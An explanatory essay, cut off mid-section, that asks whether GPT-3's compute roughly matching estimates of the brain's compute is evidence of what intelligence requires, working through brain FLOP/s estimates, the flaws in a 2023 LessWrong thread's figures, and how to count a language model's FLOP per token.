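# Is the rough match between AI compute and brain compute evidence about what intelligence requires?

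## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write. OpenAI released one of the best known, GPT-3, in 2020. It could answer questions, translate and produce passable essays, and people began to describe its abilities as human-like. Running such a program takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. The human brain also does an enormous amount, if we treat the signalling of its nerve cells as arithmetic. Common estimates put the two amounts within a few factors of ten of each other.

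People disagree about whether the match is evidence of anything. On the dependence view, the match arises because human-like ability depends on having roughly as much computation as the brain. On the accident view, it has other causes, such as chip prices or the supply of training text, and is poor evidence of what intelligence requires. Researchers have used estimates of the brain's compute to forecast when machines will equal people, so the answer affects how far to trust those forecasts.

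In early 2023, a user of the online forum LessWrong asked whether it was a coincidence that GPT-3 needed roughly as much compute (computing power) as an emulation of the human brain, meaning a software copy of its workings. The questioner estimated that GPT-3 took about 10^15 "FLOPS" to run and about 10^23 to train, and that training it from scratch in one second would take 10^30. For the brain, the questioner used a 2008 table in which the compute required rises with the emulation's biological detail, and left out the most detailed levels. These estimates put both the model and the brain between 10^15 and 10^30. The questioner thought it odd that two such different systems fell in the same "relatively narrow range", since conceivable amounts of compute extend to 10^100 and beyond.

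Several of these numbers are wrong, or do not belong side by side. Seeing why takes a handful of terms.

### Terms

- An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. A kilometre is three orders of magnitude longer than a metre.
- A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. Multiplying 3.1 by 2.7 takes one FLOP, and a count of FLOP is a total, like a distance.
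- FLOP/s is a rate, operations per second, like a speed. The first supercomputer to reach 10^15 FLOP/s was Roadrunner, in 2008; in an hour at that rate it would get through 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP.
- A parameter is one adjustable number in a neural network, the kind of program, loosely modelled on nerve cells, to which language models belong. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. People often compare a parameter with a synapse, the junction through which one nerve cell acts on another.
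- A token is the unit of text that a language model reads or writes, on average somewhat shorter than a word. A model might take in the word "unhappiness" as three tokens: "un", "happi" and "ness".
- Training is the process that sets the parameters, and training compute is all the FLOP spent on it. A rule of thumb in *Fermi Estimation for Neural Networks*, a guide to rough calculations of this kind, is 6 FLOP per parameter per token. A model with a billion parameters that learns from 20 billion tokens therefore costs 6 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^10, or 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.
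- Inference is the use of the finished model. If a model spends 10^12 FLOP on each token and writes one token a second, it runs at 10^12 FLOP/s, and an answer of 1,000 tokens costs 10^15 FLOP in total.

### What was wrong with the numbers

Two long replies examined the figures in detail. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), wrote one. Wiseman, Cavalcanti and Rieffel credit him with the comment and reuse its arithmetic in *A “thoughtful” Local Friendliness no-go theorem*, a paper on the foundations of quantum physics, to estimate how large a quantum computer would have to be to run a human-level AI.

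Christiano estimated that GPT-3 uses about 10^12 FLOP per token. If a person writes about one token a second, the figure to compare with the brain is 10^12 FLOP/s. He suspected that the questioner's figure of 10^15 was the compute needed to process about a thousand tokens together. That difference alone changes the estimate for the model by three orders of magnitude.

The 10^30 figure came from mistaking a total for a rate. As the other respondent pointed out, GPT-3's training took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in total. A machine that did all that work in one second would need to run at 3 × 10^23 FLOP/s. Getting 10^30 requires treating 10^23 as a speed and multiplying it by the roughly ten million seconds in a training run of some months. It is also easy to make the opposite mistake and treat a time as a ratio. Dividing 10^23 FLOP of training by a brain's 10^16 FLOP/s gives 10^7 seconds, or a little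 under four months of one brain's activity. Someone who overlooks the units may misread this as GPT-3 using ten million times more compute than a brain.

Both respondents also objected to comparing the compute used to train a model with the compute used to run a brain. The first is a total and the second is a rate, which should be compared with another rate. The natural comparison for a training total is the brain's lifetime compute, which is its FLOP/s multiplied by about 10^9 seconds, or some thirty years.

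The range is also too wide for two quantities within it to count as a match. It spans fifteen orders of magnitude, from 10^15 to 10^30, so the two may differ by a factor of a thousand trillion. By comparison, the other respondent remarked, the speed of light is within eight orders of magnitude of the speed of a car.

These corrections did not settle the question, though. Christiano thought the brain's productive computation was plausibly 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s, two to three orders of magnitude more than GPT-3's. A gap of that size was still strikingly small, according to another comment in the thread, because the two systems are so different that it could have been dozens of orders of magnitude. The other respondent was less sure there was a gap, estimating 10^12 to 10^17 FLOP/s for GPT-3 and 10^15 to 10^26 for a person. Those ranges are wide partly because it is hard to work out how much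 human thought corresponds to one run of the network, which produces a single token. The network can take in thousands of characters in one run, faster than anyone can read, but a person may do much more in a moment's thought than choose the next word.

### Two answers

Christiano answered that the match is "not really a coincidence". People pay attention to GPT-3 because it has begun to show human-like abilities, and he did not find it very surprising that they appeared at around human levels of compute. He expected the pattern to continue as models grew towards the brain's scale and methods became more efficient. He said he had given this about a 50% chance in 2017, before he saw GPT-2 (GPT-3's predecessor), and had since become much more confident.

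A probability recalled six years later is weaker evidence than a written forecast. Christiano went on to praise biological anchors, quantities taken from biology and used to guess how much compute an AI system needs, as a fairly good guide to the field's progress. The best-known study of that kind, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), where TAI means "transformative AI", grew out of discussions with two technical advisers and names Christiano as one of them, although Cotra adds that her conclusions are her own. Christiano may still be right, but his judgement and her report are not independent evidence.

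The other respondent also thought there was an "obvious explanation", but stated it more narrowly. They said that the kind of human-seeming thinking GPT-3 can do takes a non-negligible share of the brain's compute when done "using relatively straightforward methods like neural networks". That qualification about methods is easy to miss, but it greatly limits the claim.

### Three claims that sound alike

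"The match is no coincidence" can mean at least three things.

The necessity claim, the strongest of the three, is that no method can reach human-like ability with much less than brain-scale compute. An estimate of the brain's compute cannot establish this, as Joseph Carlsmith explained in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, his 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Suppose you want to build a bridge, and the only existing one you know of uses 100,000 bricks. You know that 100,000 bricks are enough, but not how few would do. Likewise, a figure for the brain is an amount of compute that is enough for anyone who knows how to use it. It would also be a minimum only if evolution had found something close to the most compute-efficient method possible, which needs a separate argument.

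The method-bound claim is that neural networks trained with today's methods need a sizeable share of brain-scale compute. The claim doesn't rule out that some other design, perhaps one nobody has thought of, could do the same work on a pocket calculator. Cotra's question is also method-bound. She estimates "2020 training computation requirements", the compute that training would take with 2020 methods.

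The arrival claim is that the first human-like systems appear when available compute nears brain scale, even if later ones need far less. *Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on what happens as neural networks grow, contains a version of this claim, in which the networks become steadily more intelligent as people get the compute to run them at the necessary scale.

A hypothetical case shows that some of the three claims can be false while others hold. Suppose that in 2035 somebody builds a program that matches a person at every kind of mental work and runs at 10^11 FLOP/s, a ten-thousandth of the central estimate for the brain. The necessity claim would then be false. The method-bound claim would also be false if the program were a neural network trained in the ordinary way, but the case would not count against it if the program used a new method. The arrival claim would hold either way, provided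 that the first such systems had appeared earlier and used close to the brain's level of compute.

Christiano's answer supports the arrival claim. He expected progress to come partly from greater efficiency, which means getting the same ability from less compute, so he is unlikely to have had a fixed minimum in mind. The other respondent's answer supports the method-bound claim. Neither answer supports the necessity claim, that minds require brain-scale compute.

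The arrival claim also doesn't follow from the method-bound claim unless developers try the straightforward methods first and compute is what holds them back. If they lacked data or know-how instead, the first human-like systems could come long after the hardware. According to the supercomputer figures in *A “thoughtful” Local Friendliness no-go theorem*, Roadrunner reached 10^15 FLOP/s twelve years before GPT-3 appeared. This is weaker evidence against the arrival claim than it seems, because Roadrunner was only fast enough to *run* something like GPT-3. Training it, at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, would have taken the whole machine nine or ten years. So anyone who says that compute "nears brain scale" has to specify whether they mean the compute for running a model or for training it, and whether they mean the largest machine in the world or one that a company could afford to use for months.

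### How large is a sizeable share?

Almost any result could count as "non-negligible". On the other respondent's own ranges, GPT-3 might use anything from a hundred-trillionth of the brain's compute (10^12 against 10^26) to a hundred times as much (10^17 against 10^15). Someone who likes the dependence view could count a model at 10% of the brain's compute as a success, count one at 0.1% as a success too, and attribute one at 0.001% to uncertainty about the brain. A claim that fits every possible measurement gains no support from this one. To make the claim testable, its supporters would have to specify what share counts as non-negligible before looking at the next model.

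Three thresholds are enough to judge whether a system uses a "sizeable share" of the brain's compute: 10%, 1% and 0.1%. At 10% or more, the system is within one order of magnitude of the brain, and the phrase clearly applies. At 1%, the result is ambiguous, and a believer and a sceptic could each cite it as support. The phrase can hardly describe a share below about 0.1%, so if a system with the ability in question runs on less than that, it counts against the method-bound claim.

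With the brain at 10^15 FLOP/s, the marks fall at 10^14, 10^13 and 10^12. The serious range for the brain is at least 10^13 to 10^17, however, and the marks move with it:

| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | 10% mark | 1% mark | 0.1% mark | Share reached by a model at 10^12 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^12 | 10^11 | 10^10 | 10% |
| 10^15 | 10^14 | 10^13 | 10^12 | 0.1% |
| 10^17 | 10^16 | 10^15 | 10^14 | 0.001% |

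The last column uses Christiano's figure for GPT-3. GPT-3 either meets the highest mark or misses the lowest by a factor of a hundred, depending on which respectable estimate of brain compute one picks. Fixing the brain estimate in advance is therefore as important as fixing the share.

A count of connections happens to agree with the middle row. *GPT-175bee*, a half-joking LessWrong post, proposes the bee as a unit of model size because a bee has about a billion synapses in its forebrain. If one parameter counts as one synapse, GPT-3 is 175 bees. The human neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, is about 140,000 bees, so GPT-3 is 0.125% of its size. The agreement is not very impressive, because synapses and parameters are parts, whereas FLOP/s measures activity, and the post's answer to whether one synapse equals one parameter is only "kinda-ish yeah".

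GPT-3 is also almost exactly at the 0.1% mark on the central estimate. Anyone choosing marks today knows that, so a clean test of the marks has to use other abilities or later systems.

The first step in judging the match is to estimate the brain's compute, with a range that reflects the uncertainty, and to put the model's compute in the same units. The second is to set out why one might expect a match and why one might call it an accident, then work out how much a match this close should change anyone's mind. The last is to test the rival views by checking whether vision, speech and language each show the same pattern, whether a fixed ability keeps needing less compute, and how forecasts that relied on the brain's compute have turned out.

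## Estimating how much the brain computes

People estimate the brain's computation by working out how many arithmetic operations per second (FLOP/s) a computer would need to do the brain's work, since nerve cells do not add and multiply numbers the way a chip does. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and tried four ways of making that estimate. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%.

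He also warned readers not to be too confident in these numbers, because his training is in philosophy, the experts disagreed with one another, and the ones he spoke to may have favoured low estimates.

### Counting signals between neurons

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a shorter account of the same work, puts the most weight on modelling the brain's mechanisms. A neuron (nerve cell) affects the rest of the brain through the signals it sends, so a model that reproduces those signals can leave out most of the chemistry inside the cell. The main signal is the spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs down the neuron's output fibre to its synapses. There it makes the receiving neurons more or less likely to fire in turn. The core of the estimate is a multiplication:

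FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike

The brain has roughly 10^11 neurons, and most estimates put the number of synapses per neuron between 1,000 and 10,000. That makes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses in total.

Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and many older estimates assumed average rates that high. The brain's energy supply makes such high averages implausible. Carlsmith reports that in 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated how much energy spikes use and arrived at an average of 0.16 spikes per second in the cortex. Even with assumptions that all understated the energy used, he got only 0.94. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and 13 would use more than the whole body. Recordings from living brains often show higher rates, but they may be biased towards the most active cells. Carlsmith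 settles on an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second.

**FLOP per spike.** When a spike arrives, it raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. A program can represent this with one addition, which takes one FLOP. But real synapses release their chemicals partly at random, and the effect on the voltage builds and fades over time. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP for that rise and fall. Carlsmith uses 1 FLOP as his low figure and 100 as his high one, which leaves some room for things he may have missed.

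Multiplying the low ends of the three ranges gives 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s, and multiplying the high ends gives 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s. Values from the middle of each range, such as 3 × 10^14 synapses, 0.3 spikes a second and 10 FLOP per spike, give 9 × 10^14 FLOP/s, close to the central estimate of 10^15.

The range spans four orders of magnitude. The synapse count and the firing rate contribute one each, and better measurements could narrow both. The other two come from the FLOP per spike, which depends on how much biological detail matters to thought, and that is much harder to measure.

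The model also has to compute when each neuron fires, which may take about as much compute as modeling the synapses. There are thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but a program may have to update every neuron a thousand times a second, while a synapse receives a spike only once every one to ten seconds. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, which for 10^11 neurons again gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The top of that range is enough to run the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents that flow through a neuron's membrane, though he expects many specialists to think that is more detail than necessary.

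The compute needed for learning is harder to estimate, because neuroscientists have no agreed model of how the brain learns. Simple rules that strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity on either side of it might take 3 to 5 FLOP per update. The method that artificial networks use, which works backwards from errors to adjust every parameter, takes about twice as much compute as running a network that does not learn. Both would fit within 100 FLOP per spike. David Dalrymple, one of the experts Carlsmith interviewed, thinks learning takes far more. He pictures about ten interacting quantities in each small compartment of a neuron, changing about 100 times a second, and so estimates about 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second whether or not a spike arrives. With 10^14 synapses, that comes to 10^17 FLOP/s. He adds that his figure would be a lot lower without learning and memory. This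 matters for the comparison with language models, since a finished model does not normally adjust its parameters while answering questions.

Carlsmith doubts that the brain's other signals add much to the total. Some neurons release larger molecules that drift to whole groups of cells, but it may take about 400 spikes to release a single packet of them. The brain also has about as many non-neuronal cells as neurons. Some of these cells probably help process information, but on one estimate each uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron.

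### How wrong could the count be?

The estimate could be higher if a model has to update every synapse at every moment, instead of only when a spike arrives. At a thousand updates a second, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses need 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second, and each update may take several FLOP. One computer engineer multiplied 68 billion neurons by 1,000 connections and 1,000 updates a second and got 6.8 × 10^16. His synapse count is slightly below Carlsmith's lowest, so his total is high only because of the update rate. Other researchers trained a deep neural network to imitate a detailed model of a cortical neuron. Carlsmith notes that if every neuron needed a network like that, the brain could need even more compute, about 10^21 FLOP/s.

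There is also good reason to suspect that the count is too high, because the same kind of reasoning greatly overestimates the capacity of a chip we can check. Nvidia's V100, which is often used for AI, has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. Counting one FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the chip's actual capacity of about 10^14. The right correction for brains could be much smaller, or they may need none. Carlsmith finds the arguments for budgets below his range more convincing than the arguments that more is needed.

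Carlsmith lists nine earlier estimates, from 1989 to 2017, that multiply the number of synapses by a firing rate, and they fall between about 10^12 and 10^17. Their similarity doesn't show that this approach is right, because they all use it and differ mainly in the numbers they put into it.

Neuroscientists cannot yet check estimates of how much the brain computes. They have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but nobody has built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations.

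### Enough is not the same as equivalent

Like the count of bricks in the old bridge, each of these figures is an amount that would be enough, not necessarily the minimum. Carlsmith extends the analogy by supposing that the old bridge is made of steel. You could still work out how many bricks would carry the same traffic, but it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to until you specify what you mean. You could mean the number of bricks needed to cross the river using any design, a design that resembles the old bridge, or a design your builders could realistically come up with.

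The brain's "equivalent" compute also depends on the definition. If it means the least compute that could do the brain's tasks, estimates like these give only an upper bound. If it means the compute of a program that works as the brain does, the estimate depends on how closely the program must resemble the brain. Saying that a model uses "0.1% of the brain's compute" therefore compares the model with a budget that would probably be sufficient, not with a measured quantity.

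The gap between enough compute and the minimum may be small for some tasks. Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that he expected the brain to perform at least some tasks with close to the greatest possible efficiency, using most of its resources. If so, the estimate of the brain's compute would be evidence about the minimum, at least for those tasks. Carlsmith did not investigate this claim, but the necessity claim depends on something like it being true.

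### Scaling up from one part of the brain

Another method is to find a part of the brain whose work a computer can already do, measure how much computation the computer uses, and scale up to the whole brain. The retina, a thin layer of nerve tissue in the eye, is a popular choice because researchers know its input and can record its output.

The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer could do the retina's work with 10^9 calculations a second. The whole brain is 10^3 to 10^6 times larger, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use, so his figure implies 10^12 to 10^15 for the brain. Moravec assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, but it also does other things, such as anticipating where a moving object is going. Deep neural networks that predict the firing of the retina's output cells do better on natural images, but Carlsmith estimates,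 with a good deal of doubt, that simulating a full retina this way would take 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. Scaled up in the same way, that is 10^16 to 10^20 for the brain, so the estimates based on the retina span eight orders of magnitude.

A similar calculation that uses image-recognition networks to stand in for part of the visual cortex gives 10^13 to about 3 × 10^17. Two of the inputs are guesses that Carlsmith himself calls "very made-up", so the apparent agreement with the count of spikes is only weak support for that estimate.

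This method has a more basic problem when used to compare brains with AI. It estimates a brain region's compute from a network's by assuming that the two use similar amounts when they have similar abilities, which is the claim in question.

Suppose a program running at 10^12 FLOP/s does the same work as a region that makes up 1% of the brain. The method gives 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The program and the region match at 10^12 FLOP/s only because the method assumes they do. If engineers found a way to do the same work with a tenth of the compute, the estimate for the brain would also fall by a factor of ten, even though the brain hadn't changed.

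Carlsmith wants to know how much compute would be enough, and a working program is good evidence of that, so his own reasoning isn't circular. It becomes circular when someone treats his result as an independent measurement of the brain and then finds it remarkable that AI has come so close to it. The spike count is safer for that comparison because it starts from anatomy and energy use.

### Limits from energy and communication

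The brain runs on about 20 watts. Landauer's principle gives the minimum energy that a computer must physically use to erase a bit of information. On 20 watts, an ideal computer could perform at most about 7 × 10^21 operations a second if each one erased a single bit. The limit falls to about 10^21 at 8 bits per operation, and to about 10^19 with the circuits that today's chips use for multiplication.

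A conventional computer could need more FLOP than these limits to match the brain, because a system can in theory carry out complicated computations while erasing very few bits. Carlsmith thinks this unlikely, partly because several experts were confident that the brain uses far more energy than the physical minimum on each useful step. Much of its energy goes to moving signals from one place to another, which involves no arithmetic.

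Arguments from heat are easy to get wrong. An amateur estimate from 2025 starts from the observation that the brain is about one degree warmer than the rest of the body. Warming a brain's weight of water by one degree takes 5,747 joules. Dividing this by the minimum energy of a logical step, and then by the factor of 200,000 from the V100, gives the estimate of 8.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s. But this calculation treats the 5,747 joules as heat released every second, when a 20-watt brain takes nearly five minutes to release that much. Correcting the error lowers the answer to about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s. That is within Carlsmith's range, but the agreement is very weak evidence because there is no reason to think that the brain and a V100 need the same number of logical steps per FLOP.

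The last of the four methods estimates the brain's computation from how fast information moves around it. Christiano loosely compared the brain with the V100 and found its capacity for communication similar or somewhat worse, which would suggest 10^14 FLOP/s or less. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, treated each spike through a synapse as one step along a link in a network and estimated that the brain makes 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 steps a second. Supercomputers perform 500 to 600 FLOP for each such step they can make, so the group multiplied by that ratio and got 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not vet either figure. Both depend on the assumption that brains divide their resources between communication and arithmetic in the same proportion as machines do, which is a milder version of the problem with scaling up from AI programs.

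### Why emulation is the wrong yardstick

The 2008 table that the LessWrong questioner used for the brain is the work of Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. Carlsmith gives these examples:

| What the emulation reproduces | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Activity of populations of neurons | 10^15 |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10^18 |
| The chemistry of the cells (the metabolome) | 10^25 |
| The states of protein complexes | 10^27 |
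| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

Each row estimates the compute needed to emulate the brain at a different level of detail. The figures rise from 10^15 to 10^43 because the emulation copies more, so they don't give a range for the brain's own compute. Henry Markram, who led a large brain-simulation project, has likewise estimated about 10^18 FLOP/s for a very detailed simulation and 4 × 10^29 for one that tracks the molecules.

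Sandberg and Bostrom wanted to know what it would take to copy a brain, and the detail may well matter for that. In an informal poll at a workshop on emulation, attendees placed the necessary level of detail somewhere between spiking neurons and cell chemistry, or 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. Carlsmith points out that people who attend such workshops are not a random sample. He also suspects that the 10^18 figure for spiking neurons is an error, because the method used elsewhere in the table would give 10^19.

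Doing the same work as a brain can take far less computation than reproducing the brain in detail. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, had a processor that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted to reproduce the console's behaviour perfectly needed a 3-gigahertz computer to keep up with it. Yet in the 1990s people played the same games on ordinary 25-megahertz computers, using emulators that got some of the details wrong. Someone who estimated the console's speed from the speed needed for the perfect copy would have overestimated it by a factor of a thousand.

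The right comparison for a language model is with the compute needed to do the brain's work, because the model does not emulate a brain's neurons. The estimate for emulating spiking neurons is a thousand times higher than the central estimate, and the estimate for emulating cell chemistry is ten billion times higher.

### Could a gaming computer be enough?

Some people think even 10^15 is too high. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain's algorithms work, argues that one gaming graphics card could probably run an AI that does science as well as the great mathematician John von Neumann. His claim assumes algorithms that nobody has invented yet, after people have spent a few years improving them.

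Byrnes multiplies the same quantities as Carlsmith but chooses values near the bottom of each range. He thinks 10^14 synapses is a much better guess than 10^15, because reaching 10^15 requires treating every neuron as one of the large, densely connected cells of the cortex. He prefers 0.1 spikes a second to 1, and he sees no need for more than one FLOP per spike. This gives 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. The RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, performs about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s. He would divide his estimate by perhaps another 100, since a programmer who understood the brain's methods could write them directly for a chip without simulating neurons. He admits that he doesn't justify the size of that factor.

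A computer also needs memory, and Byrnes argues that what the brain has learned would take up surprisingly little of it. He guesses that GPT-3 would compress to about 100 gigabytes and would still hold 100 times more than any one person knows about subjects like grammar, celebrity gossip and insects. One person's knowledge of such subjects would then take up about one gigabyte. He thinks that roughly a tenth of the cortex stores it, so the whole cortex would hold about ten gigabytes. As a check, a person who permanently stored 100 bits every second would accumulate ten gigabytes in 25 years. That amount spread across 10^14 synapses is less than a thousandth of a bit per synapse.

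Byrnes argues that the brain needs so many synapses to store so little information because synapses also do calculations. If a thousand different calculations use the same fact, the brain may need a thousand synapses for it, while a computer can store the fact once and look it up each time.

One reader objected that this assumes the conclusion by taking for granted that a 2022 language model already holds everything human language requires. The objection is a good one, and it means the ten gigabytes can't be used as independent evidence of a match between brains and language models. Another reader brought up Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised 9,000 books. At a megabyte each, those would fill nine gigabytes before compression, nearly all of Byrnes's ten. Byrnes later considered 100 gigabytes instead and said it made little difference to his argument.

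Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and computer hardware, made the most detailed objections. He accepts the estimate that about 10^14 spikes pass through synapses each second, but points out that nearly all synapses are idle at any moment. A graphics card reaches its top speed only when it multiplies large, full grids of numbers. To run the brain's circuits that way, it would have to process the idle connections too, which he estimates would take about 10^17 FLOP/s. The card would also have to fetch about one byte from memory for each synaptic operation, or 10^14 bytes a second. An RTX 4090 can fetch only 10^12, so the job would take about 100 cards. He doesn't think a low estimate of stored information changes this, because fast circuits are rarely compact.

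Byrnes replied that nobody has to reproduce the brain's circuits synapse by synapse. If the knowledge fits in ten gigabytes, the card can read all of it 100 times a second. Which of them is right depends on whether a compact program can do what the brain's circuits do, and that will remain unknown until someone writes such a program.

More importantly here, they hardly disagree about how much the brain computes. Cannell said he did not disagree much with a figure of 10^13 FLOP/s, and his 10^17 is the compute needed to run the brain's sparse circuits on hardware that suits them badly. Both their estimates are therefore one or two orders of magnitude below the central estimate, while Dalrymple's is two orders above it. A range of 10^13 to 10^17 still looks about right, and 10^15 is better seen as the middle of an ongoing disagreement than as a consensus.

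### Which part of the brain should count?

The brain uses some of its computation for tasks a language model doesn't do, such as regulating the heartbeat and catching a ball. Comparing the model with the whole brain may make the model look smaller than it should.

The largest single candidate for removal from the estimate is the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement and contains about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. A very few people are born without one. In 2014 doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman who had no cerebellum. She had learned to walk and talk late, her speech was slurred and she was unsteady on her feet, but she could understand and speak to other people, and she was married with a child. Her case suggests that ordinary language and thought can develop without most of the usual number of neurons, but the cerebellum may still contribute to them,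 since she began to speak late.

Leaving out the cerebellum also lowers the estimate by less than its number of neurons suggests. If compute were proportional to the number of neurons, the central estimate would fall from 10^15 to 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s. But most cerebellar neurons are tiny cells with few connections, so an estimate based on synapses would fall by less.

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, in children with severe epilepsy. Many of these children later walk, talk and attend school, even when they lose the left half, which handles most language in most people. They usually lose fine control of one hand and half of their field of vision, and outcomes vary widely with the disease that led to the operation. Adults who lose the left half recover much less language. So half a cerebrum can be enough for a great deal of human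 ability if the other half is lost early. But a factor of two is small on the scale used here, and healthy adult brains already differ in size by about that much.

A raven has about 1.2 billion neurons in its pallium, the part of a bird's brain that corresponds roughly to the cortex, and a large macaw has about 1.9 billion. The human cortex has about 16 billion. Ravens can set aside a tool they will need hours later, New Caledonian crows make hooks to pull insects out of holes, and an African grey parrot named Alex learned to name colours, shapes and small numbers. Planning and tool-making of this kind evidently do not require a human-sized cortex. However, no bird comes close to human language, the ability at issue with GPT-3. Neuron counts are also only a rough guide to compute, because they leave out how many synapses the neurons have and how often they fire.

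The most natural comparison for a language model may be with the brain areas that handle language. Byrnes puts these at about a tenth of the cortex, including areas that store general knowledge about the world. He compared 0.3 seconds of thought with GPT-3 processing one token and learning from it. If the whole cortex runs at 10^14 FLOP/s, a tenth of it would use 3 × 10^12 FLOP in that time. He estimated that GPT-3 used 3 × 10^11, a tenth as much. Cannell thought GPT-3's figure was closer to 8 × 10^11 and the brain's possibly as low as 3 × 10^11, which would mean the model used more than the brain. The inputs are so rough that the two could easily be equal.

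The result depends heavily on what we count. The table below shows the compute of a model running at 10^12 FLOP/s, Christiano's figure for GPT-3, as a percentage of three totals. The third column assumes that language areas do a tenth of the brain's computing, which is reasonable if nearly all of that computing happens in the cortex. The last column instead uses their share of the brain's neurons. A tenth of the cortex has about 1.6 billion neurons, or 2% of the brain's total.

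| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Share of whole brain | Share of language areas, at 10% of the brain | Share of language areas, at 2% of the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10% | 100% | 500% |
| 10^15 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 10^17 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.05% |

Anyone who wants to find a match can make it 10 to 50 times closer by counting less of the brain. On the central estimate, this moves GPT-3 from the lowest of the three thresholds for a "sizeable share" to the middle one or past it, with no change to the model or to what we know about neurons.

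Cannell thinks language areas are the only fair comparison. He cites studies in which the internal activity of language models predicts activity in those areas while people read or listen, and concludes that the two mostly perform the same computations. Byrnes is not persuaded. He describes a hypothetical case in which the visual cortex works exactly like one kind of neural network, but scientists have only thought of a simpler kind. They would find plenty of similarities between the simpler network and the brain but still be wrong about how the brain works.

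People with severe damage to their language areas can often still do arithmetic, play chess and reason about cause and effect, so those abilities must rely largely on other parts of the brain. Language areas are therefore a reasonable comparison for a model that can produce fluent sentences and recall facts. But much of the tissue people use to write software or prove theorems lies outside those areas, so a fairer comparison for a model that also does such work would be something closer to the whole cortex.

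## Measuring a model's compute in comparable units

A language model's compute is much easier to count than a brain's, because the model is a program and its engineers know every operation it performs. When a developer publishes a model's size, anyone can usually estimate its compute to within a factor of two. Deciding what to compare it with is harder. The options include a second of the brain's activity, the time a person needs for a task, a lifetime of learning, and the brain's number of synapses. Depending on the choice, GPT-3 ranges from 0.02% of a brain to almost a third of one.

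### What one token costs

Nearly all of a language model's arithmetic is multiplying and adding. To process a token, the program turns it into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by its parameters and adds up the products to make a new list. A toy layer that turns three numbers into two has six parameters, one for each pairing of an input with an output. It does six multiplications and six additions (counting the addition of each output's first product to zero), for a total of 12 FLOP, or two per parameter.

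The ratio is the same at any size. If N is the number of parameters the model uses for a token, then

FLOP per token ≈ 2N

GPT-3 uses all of its 175 billion parameters for every token, so a token costs about 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP.

This leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares a token with the ones before it to find which are relevant. Attention multiplies the tokens' lists of numbers by each other, so its cost depends on how much text the model has in view. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, add a second term for it:

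FLOP per token ≈ 2N + 2 × layers × context length × width

The context length is the number of tokens in view, and the width is the length of each token's list of numbers. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so with a full context of 2,048 tokens, the second term is about 5 × 10^9 FLOP, a little over 1% of the first. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, leaves attention out of its compute count because attention typically takes less than 10% of the total.

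For long tasks, 2N is a minimum because it leaves out attention, which matters more now that people give models much longer texts. A model of GPT-3's shape would use as much compute on attention as on everything else at a context of about 150,000 tokens. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), a study of how many tokens the world's AI chips can produce, includes a case with 128,000 input tokens per request, to represent programs that work through a long task in many steps. Some designs also do extra arithmetic to save memory. In Kimi K2.6, a model whose parameters anyone can download, this roughly quadruples the attention FLOP for each token it writes.

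Many recent models also use only some of their parameters for each token. The parameters are divided into separate blocks, and a small part of the network picks a few blocks to process each token. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, for example, stores 397 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion for each token (the "A17B" in its name). The N in the formula counts only these active parameters. *MemSFT* (2026), a paper on adapting models to specialist subjects, likewise counts an earlier model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, at 22 billion. On this count, Qwen3.5 uses 3.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token, about a tenth as much as GPT-3.

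### Why the first answer used 4

In the 2023 LessWrong thread, Christiano estimated that GPT-3 uses about 4 FLOP per parameter per token, twice the standard count, and so arrived at 10^12 FLOP per token. He gave no derivation for the 4, so any explanation is partly a guess, but one possible explanation comes from the questioner's source.

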